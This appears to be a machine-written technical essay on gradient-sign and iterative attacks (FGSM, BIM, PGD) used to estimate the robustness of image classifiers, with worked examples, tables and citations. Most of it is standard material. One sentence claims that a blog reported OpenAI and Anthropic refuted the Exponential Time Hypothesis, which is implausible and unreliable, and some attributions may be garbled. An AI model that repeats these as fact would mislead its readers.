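# Gradient-sign and iterative gradient attacks as cheap substitutes for minimal-distortion attacks

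## Smallest fooling changes and why they are expensive to find

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still name it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that for every deep network they studied and every image they tried, they could produce an altered copy that looked almost the same but that the network misclassified.

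Researchers have since used the effect to measure robustness. The larger the change needed to cause an error, the more robust the classifier is at that image. Procedures that look for such changes are called attacks, even when they are used only for measurement. Searching for the smallest possible change is slow, so evaluators often run a much faster attack and use the size of the change it finds instead. Whether this substitute is good enough depends on the purpose of the measurement.

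### One image, its scores and its gradient

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) opens with an image that a network classifies as "whale". The fast gradient-sign method (FGSM) alters the image in a single step so that the network classifies it as "turtle". DeepFool, the paper's own method, uses a careful search to get the same label with a smaller change.

The input to the network is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes a score $f_k(x)$, called a logit, for every class $k$ and outputs the class with the highest score. Suppose "whale" scores 12, "shark" 10 and "turtle" 9, with every other class far below.

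Training requires a single number, the loss, that measures how bad an answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, then takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With the scores above, "whale" has a probability of about 84% and the loss is about 0.17. If that probability fell to 10%, the loss would be 2.3.

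The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is again a list of $n$ numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel's value increases. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes all of them in one backward pass through the network. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, explain to students that training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while this kind of attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Changes too small to notice in any one pixel can be enough to fool the network, because an image has very many pixels and their effects on a score add up. This argument is central to the explanation of why adversarial examples exist in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014).

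### Measuring the change

Write $d$ for the change, so that the altered image is $x+d$. The distortion is the size of $d$ in some norm, and two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|d\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}, \qquad \|d\|_\infty = \max_i |d_i|.$$

The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting every one of them by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, gives an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.004 and an ℓ2 distortion of about 1.5. Turning a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distortion of 1 in both norms, so it is the larger change in ℓ∞ and the smaller in ℓ2. Distortion also depends on the pixel scale. The ℓ∞ distortion of 0.007 in the best-known example of Goodfellow and colleagues is one 8-bit step on the scale their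 network converts pixels to, not on a scale from 0 to 1.

The margin is the score of the current class minus the best score of any other class, 12 − 10 = 2 for the whale. The decision changes when the margin falls below zero. The boundary distance is the smallest distortion that brings this about:

$$d^*(x) = \min_{d} \|d\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x+d) \neq k(x), \quad x+d \in [0,1]^n,$$

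where $k(x)$ is the class the network answers with. The last condition keeps the altered image a legal image.

The distance to a class boundary depends on the gradients of the scores as well as on the margin. If all scores are linear functions of the pixels, then, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show, the ℓ2 distance to the nearest point where a rival class ties with the top class is the gap between their scores divided by the ℓ2 length of that gap's gradient. (For ℓ∞ distance, the divisor is the sum of the gradient's absolute values.) For example, if the whale–shark gap is 2 with a gradient of length 4, and the whale–turtle gap is 3 with a gradient of length 10, the shark boundary is 0.5 away and the turtle boundary only 0.3, although "shark" is the runner-up. In a real network the gradients also vary from image to image, so ranking images by margin may not rank them by boundary distance.

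### What an attack looks for

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack accepts only one class that the evaluator chose beforehand. Szegedy and colleagues used targeted attacks to make a network classify several unrelated images as "ostrich". The untargeted boundary distance is the smallest of the targeted distances, so even a targeted attack that searches perfectly can overestimate it. For example, if the whale image needs a change of 0.5 to be classified as "shark" but only 0.3 to be misclassified as something else, an attack aimed at "shark" will never find a distance below 0.5. Tables should therefore list targeted and untargeted distances in separate columns.

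Attacks also differ in what they hold fixed. A minimal-distortion attack fixes the outcome, a changed decision, and tries to shrink the change. A fixed-budget attack starts from a limit ε, the budget, and tries to cause an error within it, usually by solving

$$\max_{d} \ \text{loss}(x+d,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the correct class. FGSM belongs here, as do its iterated relatives. Such an attack yields a yes or a no at the chosen ε, and it has no reason to use less than the whole budget. If ε is ten times what the whale needs, FGSM will normally still spend all of it.

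The two formulations describe the same quantity. With a perfect attack, robust accuracy at ε (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) would equal the share of inputs that are classified correctly without an attack and lie farther than ε from the decision boundary. Real attacks can miss fooling changes that exist, so when they err, they overestimate robust accuracy or boundary distance.

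### Why every attack overestimates

Suppose an attack returns a change $d$, and the network classifies $x+d$ as "turtle". The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision, and $d$ is one such change, so the size of $d$ is an upper bound on the boundary distance. This is true of any successful attack, from random noise to the best optimiser available, as long as $x+d$ is a legal image and the same norm is used throughout. An evaluator who has run several attacks on one image can therefore keep the smallest result.

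*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) states formally that a heuristic attack proves a classifier is not robust within ε of an input if it succeeds there, but does not prove robustness if it fails. Proving that no closer adversarial example exists requires a method that bounds the distance from below.

Measuring how loose the upper bound is requires computing the true minimum, which is possible on very small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) took ten handwritten digits, ran a strong iterative attack towards each of the nine wrong labels, and then used an exact solver to narrow the interval between zero and the distance the attack had found. Where the solver finished, the attack's ℓ∞ distances were on average within about 12% of the minimum, but in many individual cases the true minimum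 was 30 or 40% lower. These gaps arise because gradient descent stops at a local minimum and sometimes starts in the wrong direction. For ranking images, the variation between cases is a bigger problem than the average gap.

### Why the exact answer is hard to get

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output $\max(0, z)$. Each unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. If the on/off state of every unit were fixed, the whole network would be linear in the pixels, and finding the smallest ℓ∞ change would be a linear program, which computers solve routinely. But $N$ units can have up to $2^N$ combinations of states, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) notes that solvers which split the problem case by case run into this growth in practice as well as in theory. Because the minimum-distortion problem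 is hard, it is still used to test optimisers. *FormuEvo* (2026), which is about finding better formulations for mixed-integer programs, includes it among its tasks, with one yes/no variable per ReLU.

Computing the smallest fooling change exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of these networks is NP-complete. They built logical AND, OR and NOT out of ReLUs, so that a network can encode any instance of 3-SAT, the standard problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses. Marro and Lombardi then showed that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier puts any image within ℓ∞ distance ε of $x$ in a different class. The same holds for other ℓp norms and for targeted attacks. One run of the network is enough to check a proposed fooling image, but no algorithm can find one, or rule one out, in polynomial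 time on every network unless P = NP. Knowing the exact distance to the boundary would answer the question for every ε, so that distance is at least as hard to compute.

Finding a guaranteed approximation is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved for the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of roughly $\ln N$ of the true minimum for a network of $N$ neurons. Nor is the hardness limited to networks with precisely set weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that worst-case hardness remains after adding a little random noise to every weight, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

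These are all worst-case theorems, and Soltanalian says the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard. NP-completeness also does not mean that the search must take exponential time. The claim that 3-SAT requires exponential time is a separate and stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Still, the limited experience with trained networks is discouraging. Weng and colleagues cite a case in which exact verification of a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons could take a few hours for one data point. Their certified lower bounds were more than 10,000 times faster to compute than the exact distances, but on small networks the exact distances were two to three times as large as the bounds.

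### How the cheap attacks took over

Szegedy and colleagues knew that the exact problem was hard and did not try to solve it. They replaced the condition "the network must answer $l$" by a penalty, and minimised

$$c\,\|d\| + \text{loss}(x+d,\, l)$$

over legal images, with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS. The constant $c$ sets the balance between staying close and reaching the target class, and since nobody knows the right balance in advance, they searched over $c$ too. Every value of $c$ means a fresh optimisation, and every optimisation means many gradients. The outcome is still an approximation, because the loss of a neural network is not convex.

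Researchers were already using the average distortion of these smallest fooling changes to compare models. On handwritten digits, the average root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.062 for a lightly regularised linear classifier, 0.14 for a heavily regularised one, and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers, which made far fewer errors on clean digits than either linear classifier.

The L-BFGS attack was much slower than FGSM when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed both on a laptop. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds per image and FGSM took 0.18 seconds. At those rates, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take nearly six days with L-BFGS and half an hour with FGSM.

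Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to provide evidence that networks behave almost linearly and to generate adversarial examples quickly enough for training, not as a measurement tool. They also said that such methods could speed up "analysis of trained networks", and others began using them for that. Kurakin and colleagues soon introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treated FGSM as one of the existing ways to estimate the smallest fooling change, though a coarse one, and compared DeepFool against it on that basis.

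### Three questions that look like one

Let $a(x)$ be the distortion a cheap attack finds on an image. Because of the upper bound,

$$a(x) = c(x)\, d^*(x), \qquad c(x) \ge 1,$$

where $c(x)$ is now the overestimate factor for that image. "Is the cheap attack a good substitute?" can then mean any of the following:

1. Does it get the size right? That requires $c(x)$ to be close to 1.
2. Does it put the images of one model in the right order, from fragile to robust? That requires $c(x)$ to vary little from image to image, compared with the boundary distances themselves.
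3. Does it put models in the right order? That requires the typical $c(x)$ to be similar from one model to the next.

An attack that does well on one of these questions may do badly on the others. If $c(x)$ were 5 for every image, the estimated distances would be five times too large but would still rank the images correctly. Marro and Lombardi make the same point with a milder case, noting that an attack that always overestimated by 10% would be as good as an exact one for many purposes, since anyone could divide the error out. Now suppose the factor is 5 throughout model A and 2 throughout model B, with typical boundary distances of 0.010 and 0.020. The estimates would be 0.050 for A and 0.040 for B, which would rank the images correctly within each model but make A look more robust when B is. Conversely, if the factor varies enough to scramble the order of the images but has the same average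 in both models, the estimates can rank the models correctly and the images wrongly.

The factor can differ between two models. A training method that makes gradients less informative without moving the decision boundary will raise the distances a gradient attack finds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned in 2015 that imprecise attacks can lead to misleading conclusions about which classifiers are robust.

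## The one-step and iterative gradient-sign attacks

FGSM and BIM both search for a misclassified image inside the ε ball, here the set of images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Both use only the sign of each entry in the loss gradient. Unlike FGSM, BIM takes several small steps and computes a new gradient before each one.

### Deriving the single step

The loss of a deep network is too irregular to maximise directly over the ε ball, so FGSM replaces it with a linear approximation around the image. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss at $x$. For a small change $d$,

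$$\text{loss}(x+d,\,y) \approx \text{loss}(x,\,y) + \sum_i g_i d_i .$$

Only the sum depends on $d$. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so each product $g_i d_i$ has its own maximum, at $d_i = +\varepsilon$ if $g_i$ is positive and at $d_i = -\varepsilon$ if it is negative. Putting the pixels together gives FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of $g$. The attack then clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The clipped result still solves the linear problem, because the range limit also applies to each pixel separately. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass.

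The solution uses the sign of the gradient because the perturbation is limited in the ℓ∞ norm. With an ℓ2 limit, the same linear problem has the solution $d = \varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues cited FGSM's success rate as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, a step of ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 99.9% on a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The researchers chose this step size, which is large at a quarter of the pixel range.

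### A case where one step is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, the approximation is not an approximation at all. Take three pixels and a margin that is linear in them with weights (3, −1, 2), and suppose the margin at the image is 1.2. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, which rises whenever the margin falls. Its gradient therefore points against the weights, and FGSM changes the pixels by ε(−1, 1, −1). The new margin is

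$$1.2 - \varepsilon\,(3 + 1 + 2) = 1.2 - 6\varepsilon ,$$

which reaches zero at ε = 1.2/6 = 0.2. Every pixel is already contributing as much as the limit allows, so no other change of the same ℓ∞ size could lower the margin further. The boundary distance is exactly 0.2. An evaluator still has to find that value of ε.

Limits on pixel values can increase the distance. If the first pixel is already at 0, it cannot decrease, so only the other two pixels, with weights −1 and 2, can contribute. The distance is then 1.2/3 = 0.4, provided those two pixels can move that far.

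In the ℓ2 norm the same step is no longer optimal. Its length is $0.2\sqrt{3} = 0.346$, while the shortest ℓ2 change, which runs along the weights, has length $1.2/\sqrt{14} = 0.321$. The sign step therefore overestimates the ℓ2 distance by 8%. For $n$ pixels and weights $w$, the overestimate factor is $\sqrt{n}\,\|w\|_2 / \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The factor is 1 if all weights have the same size, about 1.25 if they follow a bell curve around zero, and $\sqrt{n}$ if one pixel has all the weight, which is 28 for a digit of 784 pixels. In a linear two-class model the factor is the same for every image, so the sign step still ranks images correctly by ℓ2 distance, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range. In a deep network the gradient, and therefore the factor, differs from image to image. An evaluator who wants ℓ2 distances should therefore use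 the ℓ2 form of the step.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on logistic regression, a linear two-class model, trained to tell 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. Because the attack is exact for this model, the 1% of digits still classified correctly are robust at that budget. A failed FGSM attack on a deep network is much weaker evidence of robustness.

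### Repeating the step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced BIM as a straightforward extension of the one-step method. Their main subject was whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them. BIM has two settings besides ε, the step size α and the number of steps T, and it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, $x_0 = x$.
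2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, $g_t = \nabla_x \text{loss}(x_t, y)$.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign: $z = x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_t)$.
4. Clip every value of $z$ to within ε of the original value, that is, to the interval from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$.
5. Clip every value again to the valid pixel range from 0 to 1. The result is $x_{t+1}$.
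6. Go back to line 2 until T steps are done.

The order of the two clips does not matter, because the original pixel value lies in both intervals. With T = 1 and α = ε, the procedure is FGSM. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so T steps take T times as much computation as FGSM, plus a forward pass to classify the final image.

Line 4 has to limit the total change from the original image. The formula in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) clips each step instead, although the sentence above it describes the method correctly. Since α is normally smaller than ε, clipping the step does nothing, and code copied from that formula could produce changes far larger than ε. Measuring the output's distortion will catch this error.

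Kurakin and colleagues compared the two attacks on a trained Inception v3 network, using all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, ε = 2. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32 and fell to almost zero only near ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the images. BIM fooled the network more often than FGSM at every budget below ε = 48. The researchers claimed that iterative methods find finer changes that leave the picture intact, but noted that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

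The flat stretch in the FGSM results matters for measuring distance because it suggests that a linear approximation is not good over the whole range. If it were, sixteen times the budget should have fooled many more images.

### A margin that bends

Two pixels are enough to show what goes wrong. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to them, and let the margin be

$$m(u, v) = 1 - u - 0.2v + 2uv .$$

This example ignores the valid pixel range. At the original image, the margin is 1 and its slopes are −1 in $u$ and −0.2 in $v$, so FGSM raises both pixels by ε to lower it. But along the line $u = v = \varepsilon$, the margin is $1 - 1.2\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2$, which falls to a minimum of 0.82 at ε = 0.3 and then rises. The margin never reaches zero, so FGSM fails at every budget.

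The product term is responsible. The slope in $v$ is $-0.2 + 2u$, which changes sign as soon as $u$ exceeds 0.1. From there on, raising $v$ does harm, and FGSM has no second gradient with which to notice. BIM does. With α = 0.25 and ε = 0.55 it takes this path:

| Step | Position (u, v) | Margin | Slope in u | Slope in v | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | both up |
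| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.825 | −0.5 | 0.3 | u up, v down |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.8 | u up to its limit, v down |
| 3 | (0.55, −0.25) | 0.225 | −1.5 | 0.9 | v down |
| 4 | (0.55, −0.5) | 0 | −2 | 0.9 | v down to its limit |
| 5 | (0.55, −0.55) | −0.045 | | | |

The fourth step lands on the boundary, where the two classes tie, and the fifth crosses it. The final change in $v$ is the opposite of FGSM's.

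The margin is linear in $u$ for fixed $v$ and linear in $v$ for fixed $u$, so its lowest value in the ε ball, which is a square here, lies at a corner. That corner is $(\varepsilon, -\varepsilon)$, where the margin is $1 - 0.8\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon^2$. This reaches zero at ε = 0.535, which is the true distance. BIM succeeds at 0.55, which overestimates the distance by about 3%, while FGSM gives no distance.

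A ReLU network contains no smooth product terms, but its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and those jumps can reverse the best direction in the same way. In an extreme case, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that some adversarial changes pointed, on balance, against the gradient at the original image. They also found that at small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to land near the result of an iterative attack. FGSM therefore becomes less dependable the farther an image is from the boundary.

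### How large a step, and how many

A pixel can change by at most αT in a run, so αT must be at least ε for the attack to be able to use the full budget. It is easy to miss this requirement when α is fixed across a range of budgets.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined a case where an iterative attack appeared weaker than FGSM. Their model classified network traffic records, not images, and they attacked it with ten steps at budgets up to 0.30. They scored each attack by the model's accuracy averaged over the budgets, so a lower score means a stronger attack. FGSM scored 0.713. The iterative attack scored 0.761 with α = 0.01, 0.724 with α = 0.02 and 0.679 with α = 0.05. The ten steps add up to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 respectively, and only the last of these covers the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev mistakenly give the total for ten steps of 0.01 as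 0.30, and they attribute the effect to the way their data were normalised. A simpler explanation is that the smaller steps could not add up to the larger budgets, which would affect images just as much.

They recommend α = ε/T, which makes the total travel exactly ε, so a pixel reaches the ε limit only if it never reverses direction. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.55 and T = 5, this rule gives α = 0.11, and the run ends at (0.55, −0.33) with the margin still at 0.153. The pixel $v$ used one step going up and another coming back, and two more steps would make the attack succeed. In general, each step in the wrong direction adds two to the number of steps needed.

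Kurakin and colleagues allowed for a little of this by setting the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with α = 1 on the 0–255 scale. At ε = 16 that makes 20 steps, so a pixel can take two wrong steps and still reach its limit. They chose the rule heuristically, to reach the edge of the ε ball while keeping the computation manageable.

Steps can also be too large. If α = ε = 0.55 in the two-pixel example, BIM moves to (0.55, 0.55), where both slopes are reversed, so the next step returns it to (0, 0) and the cycle repeats forever. With α = 0.275, half the budget, it succeeds in four steps.

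Experiments show the same trade-off. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, compares step sizes for ten-step attacks computed on a group of detectors and tested on one left out of the group. At ε = 8/255, α = 0.01 fooled the detectors in 64.8% of cases, α = 0.03 in 57.6% and α = 0.05 in 40.1%. At ε = 16/255, the best choice was α = 0.03. The two best step sizes are about 0.3 and 0.5 of the budget, so an evaluator who varies ε should scale α with it.

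No single step size suits every model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps of an iterative attack with step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps except with extremely small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, requires the evaluator to set only the number of steps. It starts with α = 2ε and checks its progress at set points during the run. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves α and resumes from the best image found so far. It also carries part of each step into the next.

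Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, asked whether taking the sign still helps when an attack uses many steps. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, with seven steps at ε = 8/255, and tuned α for each method. Under the sign-based attack, robust accuracy was 65.5% after one step, 46.7% after three and 43.2% after seven. By then, 86.9% of pixel values had changed by exactly ε, the maximum allowed, which confirms that an iterative attack uses nearly its whole budget. Using the raw gradient instead of its sign brought only 59.1% to the limit and gave a slightly weaker attack, with 44.5% robust accuracy. A version that used raw gradients but postponed the clipping did marginally better than the sign, at 42.9%, so taking the sign weakens the attack very little.

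### Which image to keep

Textbook BIM returns the image after the last step, which may not be the best one, because a step that overshoots can lower the loss. Auto-PGD improves on this by returning the image with the highest loss. But with three or more classes, the network may classify that image correctly even when it misclassifies another image along the path. Suppose one image gets probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two others. The network is right, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.92. At another image the probabilities are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, so the network is wrong, but the loss is 0.80.

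It is safer to check the predicted class at every step and count the attack as successful if the image at any step fools the network. This adds almost no computation, since the forward pass that begins the next step already produces the scores. The attack can also stop early once an image fools the network.

### Random starts and PGD

Projected gradient descent is a general method for constrained optimisation that repeatedly takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest allowed point. Clipping does this for an ℓ∞ ball, so BIM was already an instance of projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point in the ε ball for each run and made the attack central to a theory of robust training.

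In that theory, training consists of two opposed optimisations. The inner one searches the ε ball around each training image for the change that gives the highest loss. The outer one adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on those altered images. This procedure, called adversarial training, depends on how well the inner search works. The loss has many local maxima, so a gradient method could get stuck at a poor one. The researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of ten images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The maxima it reached were far apart, but their loss values were tightly concentrated, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order attack, meaning that no other attack using only gradients would find significantly better maxima. The conjecture rests on experiments, and they accepted that isolated, much higher maxima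 could exist.

The two-pixel example shows why one random start may not be enough. From (−0.5, 0.3), with the same α and ε as before, the attack moves to (−0.25, 0.55), then to (−0.5, 0.55), and ends at (−0.55, 0.55). The margin there is 0.835, and no small change to either pixel within the ε limit lowers it. The attack succeeds from the original image and from many other points, so repeating it from several starts and keeping the best result solves the problem, though the computation grows in proportion to the number of starts.

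How much this helps depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, with these results:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

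On the adversarially trained MNIST network, FGSM caused errors on 4.4% of the digits, and the attack that used the most computation caused errors on 10.7%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On an MNIST network without adversarial training, FGSM's single step reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

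A random start also changes how much travel the attack needs. A pixel that starts at one edge of its interval must cover 2ε to reach the other, so αT should be at least 2ε. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses α = 2.5ε/T, which it calls a conventional choice, and this clears the requirement with a little to spare. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, is more generous still, with twenty steps of ε/4 on small images of clothing. Some of the original settings fall short:

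| Settings | Step size α | Steps T | Total travel αT | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ε = 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25ε | original image |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε | random |
| Same, CIFAR-10 training | 2 | 7 | 1.75ε | random |
| Same, hardest CIFAR-10 test | 2 | 20 | 5ε | random |
| *The Shape of Events* | ε/4 | 10 | 2.5ε | random |
| Durgule | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε | random |

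Evaluators combine the results of several starts in different ways. Durgule runs the attack from three starts and counts an image as robust only if all three attempts fail, which matches the definition of robust accuracy. The RAID comparison averages the success rate over three starts, which describes a typical run but makes models look more robust than they are in the worst case. The difference may be harmless when comparing models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares networks that differ in their attention mechanism, which sets how strongly each region of an image influences the others. Using three random starts per image raised the success rates but did not change which design was less robust.

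The universality conjecture has held up fairly well on the models that inspired it. Croce and Hein tested public versions of both networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes two forms of Auto-PGD. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. The lower MNIST figure came from an attack that searches at random without gradients, which the conjecture doesn't cover. On CIFAR-10, a gradient attack with a different loss reached 44.28% by itself, so PGD had missed some changes that fool the network, though not many.

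*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. However, papers use the names of these attacks inconsistently. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) treats I-FGSM, BIM and PGD as one method. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely used software library, implements BIM as ℓ∞ PGD without a random start. It also states that the original BIM aimed at the least likely class, but Kurakin and colleagues defined that attack as a separate method. Comparing published results therefore requires checking α, T, the kind of start and the loss, as the name alone is unreliable.

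### Which loss to follow

So far the attack has raised the loss of the true class. The targeted version lowers the loss of the chosen class $l$ instead, which only reverses the sign of the step:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x_t - \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x_t,\, l))\big).$$

Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability on the clean image. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. A successful attack that targets the least likely class causes a more interesting error, such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

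Targeting the least likely class made the iterative attack more successful, even though it is a harder goal. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked four ImageNet networks at ε = 16 and counted any wrong answer as a success. FGSM produced error rates of 62 to 70%, BIM with the true class 73 to 79%, and the iterative attack on the least likely class 99 to 100%. The smallest perturbation that causes any error is never larger than the smallest one that produces a chosen wrong class, so the untargeted attack must have missed successful perturbations within the ε limit.

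The cross-entropy loss is a likely reason. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is nearly flat where the network is confident of the true class, which suits training but not an attack that has to climb out of that region. Croce and Hein give the gradient, which one can rearrange as

$$\nabla_x \text{loss} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x (f_i - f_y),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. Every rival class pulls the image towards itself with a force proportional to its probability. When the network is confident, all these probabilities are tiny. The sign function protects against this up to a point, because a tiny gradient has the same signs as a large one. The protection fails when numbers become too small for the computer to represent. If the whale's scores of 12, 10 and 9 were 1,200, 1,000 and 900, the shark's probability would be about $e^{-200}$. Ordinary single-precision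 arithmetic rounds that to zero. The gradient is then zero, its sign is zero, and the attack never moves, although multiplying every score by 100 has not changed a single decision. This is a simple form of gradient masking.

A loss built on the margin avoids most of the trouble. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it rises above zero exactly when the decision changes. It compares the correct class only with its strongest rival and does not flatten out when the network is confident. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss also divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the whale, the DLR loss is −2/3 whether the scores are 12, 10 and 9 or a hundred times as large.

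On one CIFAR-10 model with extreme scores, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 79.67%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. With a targeted DLR loss, it left 41.16%. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the most reliable version of ordinary PGD left an average of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the CW loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. Replacing its fixed steps with Auto-PGD while keeping cross-entropy lowered the average only to 54.00%. For a typical model in that group, changing the loss lowered robust accuracy more than refining the step size did, and it requires no extra computation.

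One-step attacks that use the true class have another weakness, which Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. They trained an ImageNet network on FGSM images and found that it classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 8, but only 76.6% of clean images. The network had apparently learned to predict the true label from the perturbation, because the step depends on that label in a simple way. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM on the true label and suggested using the network's own prediction instead. But this doesn't change the attack on images the network already classifies correctly, which are the ones used to measure boundary distances. They also found that aiming the step at another class or taking more than one step avoids label leaking, and these remedies do change the attack on those images.

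## Turning a fixed-budget attack into a distance

FGSM and BIM take ε as an input and either fool the classifier at that ε or fail. To get a distance, an evaluator has to try many values of ε and look for the smallest that works. A badly designed search can make an image look several times more robust than it is, even when the attack itself is good.

### Shrink, then bisect

Marro and Lombardi used a two-stage search to build UG100, a dataset that pairs heuristic distances with exact ones for about 4,500 images. They first ran the attack at a series of budgets, each 0.75 times the one before, for up to 30 steps. They then bisected for 20 steps, starting with a budget that failed and a larger one that succeeded. Each step tried the midpoint and replaced whichever of the two budgets had given the same outcome. They kept the closest image that fooled the classifier.

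Starting from ε = 1, thirty reductions of 25% each bring ε down to about 0.0002, far below one 8-bit step of 0.004. The last ε that failed and the smallest that succeeded then differ by a quarter of the larger value. Halving that gap 20 times shrinks it by a factor of about a million, so almost all the remaining error comes from the attack rather than the search.

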